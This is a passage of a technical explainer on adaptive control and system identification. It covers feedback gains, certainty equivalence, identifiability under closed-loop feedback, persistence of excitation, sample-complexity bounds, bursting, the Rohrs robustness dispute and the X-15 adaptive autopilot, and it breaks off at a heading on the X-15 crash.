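# Adaptive control and system identification: learning to control a system whose dynamics are unknown

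## What does it mean to control a system whose workings are unknown?

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering concerned with controlling a system while learning how it responds. It grew out of autopilot design in the 1950s, and engineers have since used it on ships, robots and industrial processes. The related field of system identification builds mathematical models of a system's behaviour from records of its inputs and outputs. Both fields address cases where the designer knows too little about how the system will react, whereas ordinary control design assumes that this is known.

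Engineers call the system being controlled the *plant*, whether it is a chemical works, an aircraft, a power grid or an economy. The controller sets the plant's *input*, such as an elevator angle, a valve opening or a central bank's interest rate. Instruments measure its *output*, such as a pitch angle, a temperature or a rate of inflation. Anything else that acts on the plant, like a gust of wind, is a *disturbance*. A *model* is an equation or set of equations that predicts the output from earlier inputs and outputs, and its *parameters* are the numbers in those equations.

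In this field, "unknown" usually means that the form of the equations is assumed to be known and only the parameters are missing, as Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) explain in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*. They call this an idealisation. Real plants also have dynamics that the model leaves out and parameters that change over time, and these cause many of the problems with controllers that learn.

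### A plant with two unknown numbers

The simplest useful plant has one input, one output and two parameters:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + noise

For an aircraft, y could be the number of degrees by which the nose is off the pitch the pilot wants, and u the deflection of the elevator. Then a is the fraction of the current error that remains at the next step if nobody touches the controls, and b is how strongly the elevator affects the error. The noise term covers gusts and everything else the model leaves out.

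Suppose that a is 1.2 and b is 0.5. Left alone, this aircraft's error grows by a fifth at every step. A sequence of elevator movements fixed in advance (*open-loop* control) cannot help for long, because each new gust starts a fresh error that also grows. The remedy is *feedback*, which makes the input depend on the measured output. The simplest feedback rule is u(t) = −k·y(t), where k is a number the designer chooses, the controller's *gain*. Plant and controller now run together as a *closed loop*, and putting the rule into the plant's equation gives

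y(t+1) = (a − b·k)·y(t) + noise

Each step multiplies the error by a − b·k, so the error shrinks toward zero and the loop settles only if a − b·k lies between −1 and 1.

| Gain k | a − b·k | A one-degree error after ten steps, without noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.2 | 6.2 degrees, still growing |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.03 degrees |
| 2.4 | 0 | gone after one step |
| 4 | −0.8 | 0.11 degrees, swinging from side to side |
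| 5 | −1.3 | 13.8 degrees, swinging and growing |

A loop is *stable* if it stays near its target after starting near it, and *asymptotically stable* if it also returns to the target. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, add that with random disturbances one can ask for this only on average or with high probability. In the aircraft example, the error never settles to zero, and its variance equals that of the noise divided by 1 − (a − b·k)². The error variance is smallest when k = a/b, here 2.4, a setting engineers call the *minimum variance* controller.

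If a and b are known, a few lines of arithmetic show that any k between 0.4 and 4.4 stabilises the aircraft and that 2.4 works best. Without them, even the sign of k is a guess. If b were −0.5 because the elevator had been wired backwards, a gain of 2.4 would more than double the error at each step.

### One controller for many plants, or one that changes

A designer who knows the parameters only roughly can look for a single k that works across the whole range of plausible plants. This is *robust control*, and it often suffices, but it has limits. In the same example, the elevator has less effect in thin air, so b falls as the aircraft climbs. With a at 1.2, a fixed k keeps the loop stable as long as b stays between 0.2/k and 2.2/k. The upper limit is eleven times the lower one whatever k the designer picks, so no fixed gain can keep the loop stable if the elevator's strength varies by more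 than a factor of eleven. Performance suffers well before the loop becomes unstable. With k at 2.4 and b down to 0.1, the loop is still stable, but the variance of the error is about thirteen times what it would be with k = 12, the right gain for thin air.

*Gain scheduling* avoids this problem if the change is linked to something measurable. The designer works out good gains beforehand for a range of altitudes and speeds, and the controller looks them up in flight. This requires no learning during operation, but the designer has to know the plant well enough to fill in the table.

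An *adaptive controller* changes its own settings in response to how the plant behaves. Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides, *Adaptive Control*, draw it as two loops: an ordinary feedback loop that steers the plant, and a second loop around it that adjusts the controller's parameters. The X-15, an American rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, shows why the second loop is useful. Over the programme, the dynamic pressure on the plane, the force of oncoming air that makes control surfaces work, ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) lists among the system's advantages that the designers did not need accurate prior knowledge of the plane's aerodynamics, and that the plane responded to the pilot in nearly the same way at essentially all aerodynamic flight conditions. It also notes that most of the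 pilots' remarks about unusual handling concerned a different feature of the controls, so the X-15 is not a clean comparison of adaptive with fixed control.

### Estimating the plant, or adjusting the controller

The *indirect* method finds a good gain by using a model. The controller estimates a and b from the record so far and computes k from the estimates. The usual estimator is least squares, which picks the values that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. The recursive form corrects the previous estimate by some fraction of the latest prediction error, so the computer doesn't need to keep the whole record.

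Computing k = a/b from estimates as though they were the true values is an instance of *certainty equivalence*. Bernhardsson and Åström state the principle as "Design as if the estimates were correct" and credit it to the economist Herbert Simon. It splits one hard problem into two easier ones, and nearly all adaptive control uses some version of it. Its weakness is that the controller acts the same way whether an estimate is rough or precise. Suppose the aircraft's elevator strength is 0.5 but an early, noisy estimate is 0.1. The computed gain is then 12, the multiplier a − b·k is −4.8, and the error grows almost fivefold at every step until the estimate improves.

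The estimate determines the input, and the input shapes the data used for the next estimate. Even if the plant is linear, the closed loop that includes the estimator is nonlinear, and the condition on a − b·k applies only while k is constant. Annaswamy and Fradkov conclude that a true deployment of certainty equivalence is "difficult if not impossible". They write that designers instead look first for a stable controller, then for accurate parameters, and last for the best possible performance.

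The *direct* route skips the model and adjusts the controller's settings from the error. For the aircraft, one such rule adds a small multiple of y(t)·y(t+1) to k at every step. If two successive errors have the same sign, the last correction was too weak and k goes up; if the signs differ, the correction overshot and k comes down. The rule never estimates a or b, but the sign of b must be known, because if the elevator worked backwards, the rule would keep moving k in the wrong direction.

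More elaborate direct schemes, known as *model reference adaptive control*, simulate a system that behaves as the designer wants the plant to behave. They then adjust the gains to make the plant match this *reference model*. Vernade and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated joint whose damping ratio drops abruptly from 10 to 0.1. The controller's gains shift soon after the change, and the joint keeps following its target. Their simulation has no disturbances, and the method assumes that some setting of the gains would make the plant match the reference model exactly, which a designer can rarely check in advance.

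The X-15 also had a reference model, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll, but it set its gains by a cruder method. The gain rose automatically until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, and a device that monitored the oscillation then kept it below a preset size. The plane therefore always flew at about the highest gain at which it stayed stable. NASA staff report that the pilot's commands could lower the gain at bad moments, and that the gain sometimes rose past the critical value and the plane's motions diverged.

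In practice the two routes can overlap. Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, analysed a controller that combines a least squares estimator with a minimum variance rule computed from the estimated model. They proved that, for a broad class of linear plants, if the estimates converge, the controller becomes the minimum variance controller that a designer who knew the plant's dynamics would have chosen. They found this "somewhat surprising" because the least squares estimates are biased.

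In a numerical example from Bernhardsson and Åström, the true plant has a = 0.9 and b = 3, and part of each step's noise carries over to the next. Their self-tuner assumes b is 1, ignores the carry-over and estimates only a. The estimate tends toward 0.2, which is badly wrong as a model parameter, but the resulting controller gain is also 0.2, exactly the minimum variance gain for the true plant. This happens because the estimate settles only when successive outputs are uncorrelated, and only one stable gain makes them so for this plant. The theorem describes where the estimates end up if they converge, but does not guarantee that they will.

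### Three speeds

How well adaptive control works depends heavily on three time scales: how fast the closed loop reacts, how fast the controller identifies the plant, and how fast the plant itself changes. The easiest case is when the loop reacts fastest, learning is considerably slower, and the plant changes more slowly still.

If learning is as fast as the loop, the estimates follow individual gusts and k jumps about with them. We can then no longer treat k as fixed when checking stability, and in plants with more than one internal variable, switching quickly between gains that are each stable on their own can make the system unstable. If learning is slower than the plant changes, the estimates are out of date. For example, suppose the aircraft is descending from thin air, where b is 0.1 and a gain of 12 is a good choice. That gain keeps the loop stable only until b reaches 0.18. If the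 controller has not lowered k by then, the loop goes unstable, even though every estimate was accurate when it was made.

The middle speed therefore has to fall between the other two, which may be close together. An X-15 flight lasted about twelve minutes after release from its carrier aircraft, most of the change in the plane's dynamics came during re-entry, and the response the designers wanted took half a second. An economy is harder to control in this respect, because it can take quarters or years to react to policy.

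### From autopilots to reinforcement learning

Adaptive control was first developed for fast aircraft. P. C. Gregory wrote in the proceedings of a 1959 Air Force symposium (quoted in slides from Lund University) that flight control systems were taking a great deal of time to develop and that the existing ones could not meet future needs. Air Force studies in 1956 had already established that a self-adjusting system was feasible in theory, and tests in F-94 and F-101 jets followed. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues published the MIT rule, which moves each controller setting in the direction that reduces the error. Others soon found that it can make a loop unstable. Around 1960 Feldbaum pointed out that an ideal controller would choose its inputs partly to learn from them, an idea called *dual control*. One X-15 flew 65 times with an adaptive system from December 1961, and pilots generally rated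 it as highly as the fixed-gain X-15s or higher. In November 1967 that plane broke up in a dive, killing its pilot, after the adaptive system had begun an oscillation that prevented recovery, according to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They describe how the field turned from performance to provable stability in the following decades. The main tool was the Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that the designer shows can never increase. The self-tuning regulator of 1973 came from separate work on the statistics of noisy industrial processes. It needed little enough computation to run on a small process computer, and commercial products followed around 1980. Work in the 1980s dealt with disturbances and neglected dynamics, which the early stability proofs had left out. By the early 1990s researchers were connecting adaptive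 control with *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices from the rewards that follow them. The title of a 1992 paper by Sutton and colleagues calls reinforcement learning "direct adaptive optimal control".

Reinforcement learning researchers and control engineers still work differently, which Vernade and colleagues trace to the settings where the two fields developed. Reinforcement learning developed largely in simulators, where a program can fail a million times without damaging anything, and its researchers look for the best achievable performance and judge methods on benchmarks. Control engineers worked with physical plants that could break, so they put stability first and expect a proof of it. The gap has been narrowing. Vernade and colleagues combine the two approaches in a simulated running robot, using reinforcement learning to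 choose the movements and model reference adaptive control to keep the joints following them as friction changes.

Both fields also face the question of how much a controller needs to learn about its system. Many adaptive controllers hold a plant on target without the varied signals, or *persistence of excitation*, that accurate parameter estimates require. In the words of Vernade and colleagues, they "learn only the information necessary". For the aircraft with two unknown numbers, finding that a gain of 2.4 works best determines only the ratio of a to b. The values could be a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, or a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, although the first aircraft is unstable when left alone and the second is not.

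## When can records of inputs and outputs reveal how a system works?

A record of inputs and outputs determines a model's parameters only if no other parameter values would have produced the same record. This property, called *identifiability*, depends on the experiment as well as the system being controlled. The two aircraft share a best gain of 2.4, so knowing that gain cannot distinguish them. Letting go of the controls for a few steps can, because one aircraft's error grows and the other's shrinks.

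A model is *structurally identifiable* if unlimited, noise-free data would determine its parameters. Some models are not identifiable from any experiment. Suppose the command passes through a linkage that multiplies it by g before it reaches an elevator of strength h. Then b is g·h, and no record of commands and pitch angles can distinguish g from h, because a linkage of 2 with an elevator of 0.25 behaves the same as a linkage of 0.5 with an elevator of 1. Models with hidden internal variables have the same problem on a larger scale. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, point out that an engineer can rewrite such variables in other coordinates and get different parameters with identical input-output behaviour.

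This ambiguity often does no harm. Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, study a learner whose rewards depend on its actions and on a hidden state that those actions also affect. Even if the internal parameters are unidentifiable, the learner can estimate how each action changes later rewards, which is enough to plan a good sequence of actions.

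*Practical identifiability* depends on the data at hand, which are finite and noisy. Even if a model is structurally identifiable, a year of measurements may narrow b only to between 0.1 and 0.9.

### How feedback hides the plant

Take an aircraft with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, flown by a fixed controller with k = 1. Since u(t) = −y(t) at every step, its pitch error follows

y(t+1) = (0.9 − 0.5·1)·y(t) + noise = 0.4·y(t) + noise

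The record can reveal the multiplier 0.4 to any precision, given enough time. It cannot reveal a and b separately, because every pair with a − b = 0.4 predicts the same outputs from the same gusts. An engineer who picks one of these pairs and computes the minimum variance gain a/b from it can end up with very different controllers:

| a | b | Best gain if this pair were true | Multiplier of the real aircraft under that gain |
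| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 (true) | 0.5 (true) | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | −1.6, unstable |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −3 | 2.4, unstable |

The fourth pair fits the record exactly as well as the true pair, but the gain computed from it makes the real error swing from side to side and grow by 60% at every step. The pair a = 0.4 and b = 0 fits too, so the record does not even rule out an elevator that has no effect. Least squares cannot choose between these pairs, since the sum of squared errors is the same all along the line a = 0.4 + b. A recursive estimator ends up at a point on the line that depends on its starting guess.

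More data of the same kind would not change this, and neither would larger gusts, because the fixed rule linking input to output makes y and u move together. Tsiamis and colleagues show that the same problem arises for linear plants of any size whenever the input is a fixed multiple of the state. A central bank that sets interest rates by a fixed rule produces a similar record, which is one reason economists struggle to estimate the Phillips curve, the relation between unemployment and inflation, from statistics.

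In one special case, the records are enough to identify the best gain even though they don't reveal the true parameters. If the controller already uses the minimum variance gain of 1.8, the multiplier is zero, so every pair that fits the records satisfies a = 1.8·b, and all of these pairs have the same best gain. Åström and Wittenmark's self-tuning regulator can therefore settle on the right gain with the wrong parameters.

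The exception disappears if the designer also penalises elevator movement, for example by minimising the average of y² + u². The best gain for the true aircraft is then about 0.62, which gives a multiplier of 0.59. The false pair a = 0.65 and b = 0.1 also fits the record made under that gain, but its best gain is only 0.11. Tsiamis and colleagues derive the general result: whenever the best closed loop has a nonzero multiplier, some change in the parameters leaves the record the same but alters the best controller, so the record from an optimal controller cannot confirm that it is optimal.

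### Signals that vary in enough ways

*Persistence of excitation* is the condition that rules out such ambiguities. Engineers state it for the *regressor* φ(t), the list of signals that the unknown parameters multiply, which for the aircraft is the pair (y(t), u(t)). Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, define it in continuous time. The regressor is persistently exciting if there are positive numbers T, α and β such that, for every starting time t,

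α·I ≤ ∫ φ(τ)·φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≤ β·I, with the integral running from t to t + T

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inequalities compare matrices. The left-hand inequality means that, for any weights c₁ and c₂ whose squares add up to one, the square of c₁·y + c₂·u must total at least α over every window of length T. So no weighted combination of y and u can stay at zero or fade toward it. Under the rule u = −k·y, the combination u + k·y is always zero, so the condition fails however much y varies. The upper limit β only excludes signals that grow without bound.

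Excitation is persistent only if the condition holds for every starting time. Suppose the aircraft with a = 0.9 flies without a controller or gusts, and the pilot moves the elevator to one degree and holds it there. The pitch error climbs toward b/(1 − a), which is 5 degrees, and covers nine tenths of the distance in about 22 steps. The shape of the climb determines a, but once the error settles, each new measurement only repeats the final value. An estimator that discounts old data, as it should if the plant may change, will gradually lose the information from the climb. The remaining data determine only the ratio b/(1 − a), which is also 5 degrees when a = 0.5 and b = 2.5.

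Counting the frequencies in a planned input is a quick way to check whether it can reveal a model's unknown parameters. Once the start-up has faded, a linear plant responds to a sine wave with another sine wave of the same frequency, so each frequency supplies two numbers, the size and the timing of the response. A constant input supplies only one number because its response has no timing, and an input that flips sign at every step also supplies only one. A model with ten unknown parameters needs at least five sine waves of different frequencies, while the aircraft needs only one. With a sine wave that repeats every four steps, the true aircraft responds with 0.37 degrees of pitch per degree of elevator, and the false one that matched it at rest responds with 2.24.

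The count assumes that all variation comes from the input, but gusts can supply some of the missing variation. If the elevator stays at one degree in gusty air, the speed at which gust errors fade reveals a, and the average error then gives b. This works only if the gusts average out to zero, since a steady wind would look like a stronger elevator.

### Restoring what the loop hides

To separate a from b in flight, the controller can add a small signal d(t) that owes nothing to the output:

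y(t+1) = (a − b·k)·y(t) + b·d(t) + noise

Now y and d vary independently, so regressing the next output on both gives b as the coefficient of d and a − b·k as the coefficient of y. Since k is known, we can then solve for a. The signal d is called a *probing signal*. It works for the same reason as a randomised trial, because it is unrelated to the gusts or the aircraft's condition, and so any later change correlated with it must be its effect.

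Changing the gain also works. With k = 1 the multiplier is 0.4, and with k = 2 it is −0.1. Subtracting the second from the first gives b = 0.5, and then a = 0.9. Both gains are safe for this aircraft and the method needs no extra signal, but it assumes that a and b stayed the same between the two periods.

Signals from outside the loop can serve the same purpose as a deliberate test signal. For example, when a pilot commands a new pitch angle, the elevator moves for reasons unrelated to gusts. *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks* (2016) shows that such a signal at the process input of a simple feedback loop makes both the plant and the controller identifiable from one record. Identifiability can also depend on knowing the controller, as *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) illustrates with a process that has a gain A and a time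 constant τ. Records of the process running alone determine both A and τ. With a controller of unknown gain in the loop, they determine τ but not A. If the engineer knows the controller's gain and an outside signal varies, both are identifiable again.

A more complicated controller can remove the ambiguity without any outside signal. Suppose the aircraft's controller reacts to a reading one step old, so that u(t) = −y(t−1). The next error then depends on y(t) through a and on y(t−1) through b. Under gusts these two readings have a correlation of 0.6 but are not proportional, so least squares can separate the coefficients. This relies on knowing that y(t−1) affects the next error only through the controller. If it might also have a direct effect, least squares can estimate only the two effects combined, and the controller would have to use even older readings to separate them. *Closed Loop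 Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), on models of electricity demand, states that, in general, accurate identification requires feedback of sufficiently high order.

Gusts that last longer than one step cause a different error. Suppose a fraction c of each gust carries over to the next step and the engineer's model ignores this. The estimate of b stays correct because the probe is independent of the gusts. The estimate of a is too high by c times the gust variance divided by the variance of y, since lingering gusts look like errors that are slow to fade. Stronger probing increases the variance of y and so reduces this bias. The study of electricity demand similarly finds that the bias is small if outside signals are large compared with the system's internal noise.

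Switching the controller off for the test would be dangerous for an aircraft with a = 1.2, and *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) notes that feedback cannot safely be removed from unstable plants. Its method estimates a plant's response from a single closed-loop record, with error guarantees and without knowledge of the controller. Closed-loop tests can even be the better choice. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) mentions that they can be shorter and that the plant behaves more nearly linearly, since feedback keeps it close to its operating point.

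### How many observations it takes

Suppose the probe is +s or −s at random, with equal chances, and that the noise has standard deviation σ after allowing for y(t). Outputs that follow +s are on average 2·b·s higher than outputs that follow −s. With N independent observations, half of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2σ/√N. Dividing by 2s gives the standard error of the estimate of b:

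e = σ/(s·√N), so N = (σ/(e·s))²

Halving the probe or doubling the precision therefore requires four times as many observations. To tell the true b of 0.5 from the false 0.1 with a margin of two standard errors, e has to be 0.2. If the noise is one degree, a probe of half a degree needs 100 observations, a tenth of a degree needs 2,500 and a hundredth needs 250,000. With the smallest probe, b is structurally identifiable but may not be practically so. At ten observations per second, collecting 250,000 observations from the aircraft would take about seven hours. At one observation per quarter, even 100 observations take 25 years. A larger probe saves time but disturbs the aircraft more.

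The rule also applies when the plant's own fluctuations serve as the test signal. For a plant without input, y(t+1) = a·y(t) + noise, the standard deviation of y is σ/√(1 − a²). Substituting this for s gives N = (1 − a²)/e², which agrees with a classical result that Tsiamis and colleagues cite. Learning a to within 0.01 takes about 1,900 observations if a is 0.9 and 8,400 if it is 0.4. Plants that return to rest faster therefore take more observations to learn, and a good controller speeds up that return.

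This formula and most older theory describe large samples. Since about 2018 researchers have worked out guarantees for records of a given finite length. For a stable plant with n internal variables, all of them measured, and m inputs, Tsiamis and colleagues give a sufficient record length of the form

T ≥ C · max(τ, 1/(ε²·SNR)) · (n + m) · log((n + m)/δ)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and C is a constant. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio for the combination of signals that moves least. If SNR is s²/σ², the term 1/(ε²·SNR) is the rule derived above. The result also accounts for the number of variables, which increases the data needed roughly in proportion, and the required confidence, which has a small effect because it enters through a logarithm. It also includes a *burn-in time*, governed by τ, before which the record is too short for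 any guarantee because some part of the plant has not yet moved enough.

Tsiamis and colleagues review proofs that every method needs a record that grows with 1/(ε²·SNR) and with n, so least squares is close to optimal. They also show that observations need not be independent draws, as long as the noise at each step is new. In their simulations of plants with 25 variables, one continuous record gave about the same error as independent samples, even when a disturbance took around 100 steps to die out. Probing with sine waves chosen using the data so far takes fewer observations than random probing.

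These guarantees are more useful for understanding what makes a plant difficult to identify than for planning a test. Their constants are typically far larger than large-sample formulas suggest, and both the signal-to-noise ratio and the best probing signal depend on the plant that the engineer is trying to learn. An engineer can instead compute a confidence region from the data, but this region is narrow only in the directions that the signals have explored, and it relies on the true plant being among the models considered.

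### Plants that are hard to learn

A signal that reaches part of a plant only through other parts may be very weak by the time it gets there. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (Tsiamis and Pappas, 2021) gives an example with three variables. Noise moves the third variable, the third moves the second with strength β, and the second moves the first with strength α. If β is tiny, the second variable hardly moves, and learning α takes a very long record. Since β can be arbitrarily small, no fixed record length is enough for every plant of this kind, even though noise eventually reaches all three variables.

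Tsiamis and Pappas then exclude such extreme cases by requiring every plant to stay a minimum distance away from having a part that no signal reaches. Learning can still be very slow. For plants with n variables they prove that any algorithm needs, in the worst case, at least

N ≥ 4ⁿ⁻³/(3ε²) · log(1/δ)

observations. Going from 10 variables to 20 multiplies this bound by about a million. The sample-size rule explains the 4. In a long chain where each variable passes on less than half of its movement to the next, every link at least halves the effective probe s, and half the probe means four times the observations. The engineer can keep the record short by making the input exponentially larger instead, which is rarely an option with real equipment.

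The practical way to shorten the required record is to add inputs at more points in the plant. The record's length depends most on the length of the chain from the nearest input or noise source to the most distant variable, which engineers call the *controllability index*. Tsiamis and Pappas prove that the required record grows at most exponentially with this index, and only polynomially with the number of variables if the index is fixed. In their simulations of a chain, the required record grew exponentially when the only input was at the end, and still did after they added a second input halfway along. It grew polynomially when every other variable had an input.

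The bound concerns the worst plant in a class, and many plants are far easier to identify. *Sample Complexity Lower Bounds for Linear System Identification* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2019) derives limits for individual plants. Without control inputs, these limits depend only on how strongly noise reaches each part of the plant within a given time. A controller that concentrates on performance may still face the same difficulty. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) shows that the performance lost while learning to control a plant can also grow exponentially, and that this loss can persist long after start-up.

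### Learning part of a plant

When the signals vary in only some directions, an estimator can learn the parameters in those directions and leave its estimates in the others unchanged. Cao and colleagues call this condition *partial persistent excitation*. In one of their examples, the regressor's two entries are sin t and −sin t. Both keep varying, but one is always the negative of the other, so the output depends only on the difference between the two parameters. The same happens with the aircraft under k = 1, where u is always −y and only a − b is identifiable.

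One algorithm uses incoming data to identify the directions that the signals explore. Without noise, its estimates in those directions approach the true values exponentially fast. With noise, they approach a least squares solution that discounts older data so that the estimates can follow slow changes. Ordinary least squares is neither robust nor optimal under these conditions.

Several estimators can also pool their information. If two identical aircraft fly with k = 1 and k = 2, data from the first show only that a − b = 0.4 and data from the second only that a − 2b = −0.1, but together they determine both parameters. Cao and colleagues prove that this works for networks of sensors that observe the same unknown parameters, provided that every direction is explored by at least one sensor and that information can travel from any sensor to any other. Each sensor relies on its own data where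 they are informative and on its neighbours elsewhere. Without noise, all the estimates converge to the true values, and with noise they end up close to them.

Unexplored directions remain a hazard for a single controller because the data do not constrain its estimates there. If the estimates drift far enough, the loop can suddenly become unstable, which is known as *bursting*. *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) lists avoiding bursting as a benefit of learning the true parameters, which the paper's controller does when its signals are persistently exciting.

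## Why do controllers that learn sometimes become unstable?

An adaptive controller's outer loop, which adjusts the settings, can become unstable even if most of the settings it passes through would be safe when held fixed.

### Adapting too fast, or on the wrong signals

The MIT rule adjusts the settings to shrink the squared gap between the plant's output and a reference model's. Suppose that the only unknown is how strongly the plant responds, so the controller multiplies the pilot's command r by an adjustable number θ. The rule is then

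dθ/dt = −γ·e·y_m

Here y_m is the output of the reference model, e is the plant's output minus y_m, and γ sets the speed of adaptation.

A change in θ takes time to affect e. If the plant and the reference model both respond through two successive one-second lags, and the plant's true strength is 1, then for a constant command r the loop is stable only if γ·r² is less than 2. Above that limit, each correction arrives after the error has begun to reverse, and θ and the output swing more and more widely. Near the limit, one swing takes about six seconds, close to the plant's own response time. Annaswamy and Fradkov attribute the rule's instability to this kind of lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters.

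Because the stability limit depends on the square of the command, a controller with γ = 0.5 works well for a command of 1 but goes unstable for any command above 2. A designer who tested only small commands would miss this instability. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, lists the "unpredictable failure of the MIT rule" among the reasons practitioners were right to distrust adaptive control.

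Slower adaptation prevents this resonance but does not help if the model is wrong at the frequencies in the command. When θ changes slowly, the average of e·y_m determines whether it rises or falls. If θ is too high, the plant's output is too large, and the average is positive as long as the plant and the reference model move roughly together. If the plant's response to a sine wave lags the model's by more than a quarter of a cycle, the average has the wrong sign and the rule raises θ when it should lower it.

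Small omissions from the model can cause such a lag. Suppose the real plant contains an extra fast part, which engineers write as 229/(s² + 30s + 229), where s stands for the rate of change. It delays slow signals by only about 0.13 seconds, but its lag reaches a quarter of a cycle at √229, or about 15 radians per second (2.4 cycles per second). For any faster command, θ runs away whatever the value of γ, and a smaller γ only makes it do so more slowly.

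### Drift and bursting

Estimates can also go wrong when nothing much is happening. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, analyses a very small example. In the notation used for the aircraft, the plant is

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t) + w

where w is a constant push, such as a steady wind, that the controller's model leaves out. The controller estimates only a. Its input is u = r − â·y, where â is the current estimate and r is the *set-point*, the constant value at which the output should stay.

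This system's only equilibrium is y = r and â = a + w/r. There the output is exactly right but the estimate is off by w/r, because at a constant output a push of w has the same effect as an extra w/r in the parameter a. The loop's true multiplier is then a − â = −w/r. With a = 1.5, r = 1 and w = 0.9, the estimate settles at 2.4 and the multiplier at −0.9, so the loop is only just stable. If w is larger than r, the multiplier goes past −1 and the output swings above and below the set-point by growing amounts. At the adaptation speed that Åström uses, this already happens at a w of about 0.955.

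The swings then correct the estimate. At every step the estimator changes â by

γ·[(a − â)·y² + w·y] / (α + y²)

where α is a small constant that keeps the steps from becoming too large. The first term in the square brackets always pulls â toward the true a. The second has the sign of y, so it pushes â steadily upward while y sits at the set-point, but it largely cancels once y swings to both sides of zero. The estimate therefore moves back toward a, the loop becomes stable, the output returns to the set-point, and the drift begins again. This is the cycle of *bursting*. The output does not run away, but it never settles either.

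Åström also shows that noise alone can produce bursts. Sensor noise enters the settings through the adaptation rule, where it multiplies the signals instead of adding to them. In his simplest model, the output would decay steadily if its decay rate were constant, but random fluctuations in that rate give the output a fat-tailed distribution, in which rare excursions are much larger than a bell curve would predict. If the fluctuations are strong enough, the variance of the output is infinite even though its average still returns to zero. The excursions are lopsided when the noise in the settings is correlated with the noise acting directly on the output.

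Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that small disturbances can cause large bursts for a wide class of estimators. While the plant's signals are small, a disturbance, however small, can make the data match a wrong set of parameters exactly, and a good estimator will converge to that set. If the signals then become large in the right direction, the prediction error is proportional to the error in the parameters. Its worst-case size depends on how far the estimates could drift, and barely on the size of the disturbance.

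In Tsakalis's simulation, the plant's output changes at a rate equal to its input, and the correct feedback setting is −1. For 85 time units the command is small, and a disturbance of at most 0.5 pushes against the output with five times the output's size. Because the disturbance stabilizes the output in the controller's place, the feedback setting drifts toward 4, so the controller pushes the output further from its target. Then the disturbance stops, the command rises to 1, and the output grows rapidly until the estimator recovers. Tsakalis repeats this sequence several times, and the bursts do not fade.

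### The dispute over Rohrs's simulations

Around 1980, engineers had proofs that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs required the designer to know an upper limit on the number of lags in the plant and its exact *relative degree*, roughly the number of lags between the input and the output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, objected that real plants always have unmodelled fast dynamics and disturbances.

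One explanation is that all these controllers adjust their settings by multiplying the error by a measured signal and accumulating the product over time. If the error and the signal both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product usually has a nonzero average, so the setting grows without limit. Eventually either the growing setting or the growing response at that frequency destabilises the loop.

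The simulated plant was 2/(s+1), a one-second lag with a gain of 2, followed by the fast part 229/(s² + 30s + 229). The controller was designed for the one-second lag alone. In the first simulation, the command was a constant plus a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's output is exactly half a cycle behind its input. The output and the controller settings grew until the loop became unstable. A sine wave at 8 radians per second caused no instability in simulation. In other simulations, the command was constant and a disturbance caused the instability. The output seemed to settle, but the feedback setting kept drifting until the loop failed.

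Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that existing adaptive controllers "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". They extended this conclusion to Åström and Wittenmark's self-tuning regulator.

The 1983 report also corrects errors that two colleagues had pointed out in the earlier simulations. In the 1982 simulations, disturbances of a few millionths were enough to cause instability. The corrected versions use disturbances between tens of thousands and a million times larger. The difference matters because small disturbances act so slowly. With a command of zero, the adaptation law raises the feedback gain at a rate equal to the square of the measured error, so the gain can only go up. The loop goes unstable when the gain, which starts at 0.65, passes about 17. A constant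 disturbance of 3 takes it there in about 13 minutes, but a disturbance of three millionths would take about 25 million years. Rohrs and colleagues still held that a persistent disturbance of any size would eventually destabilise the loop, which is true of the equations but has little bearing on a plant with very small disturbances.

Åström replied in 1983, and Anderson later described the counterexample as one that "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms". The argument in defence of adaptive control is that the simulations used signals from which no estimator could have learned a useful model. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant's output is about 0.06 times its input, with the sign reversed. A one-lag model can reproduce that only if its strength has the opposite sign from the real plant's, like the elevator wired backwards. A constant command doesn't provide enough information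 for a controller to learn two settings. For commands that vary over several seconds, the plant is close to 2/(s+1), and a controller that adapts to them would learn roughly the right values.

This is a better answer to the simulations with bad commands than to those with disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that a designer can keep fast sine waves out of the command, but a designer can't control the disturbances. Varied commands protect against drift only if they outweigh the disturbances, and a plant held at a constant set-point for months may not receive any varied commands.

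### What the adaptive system did in the X-15 crash

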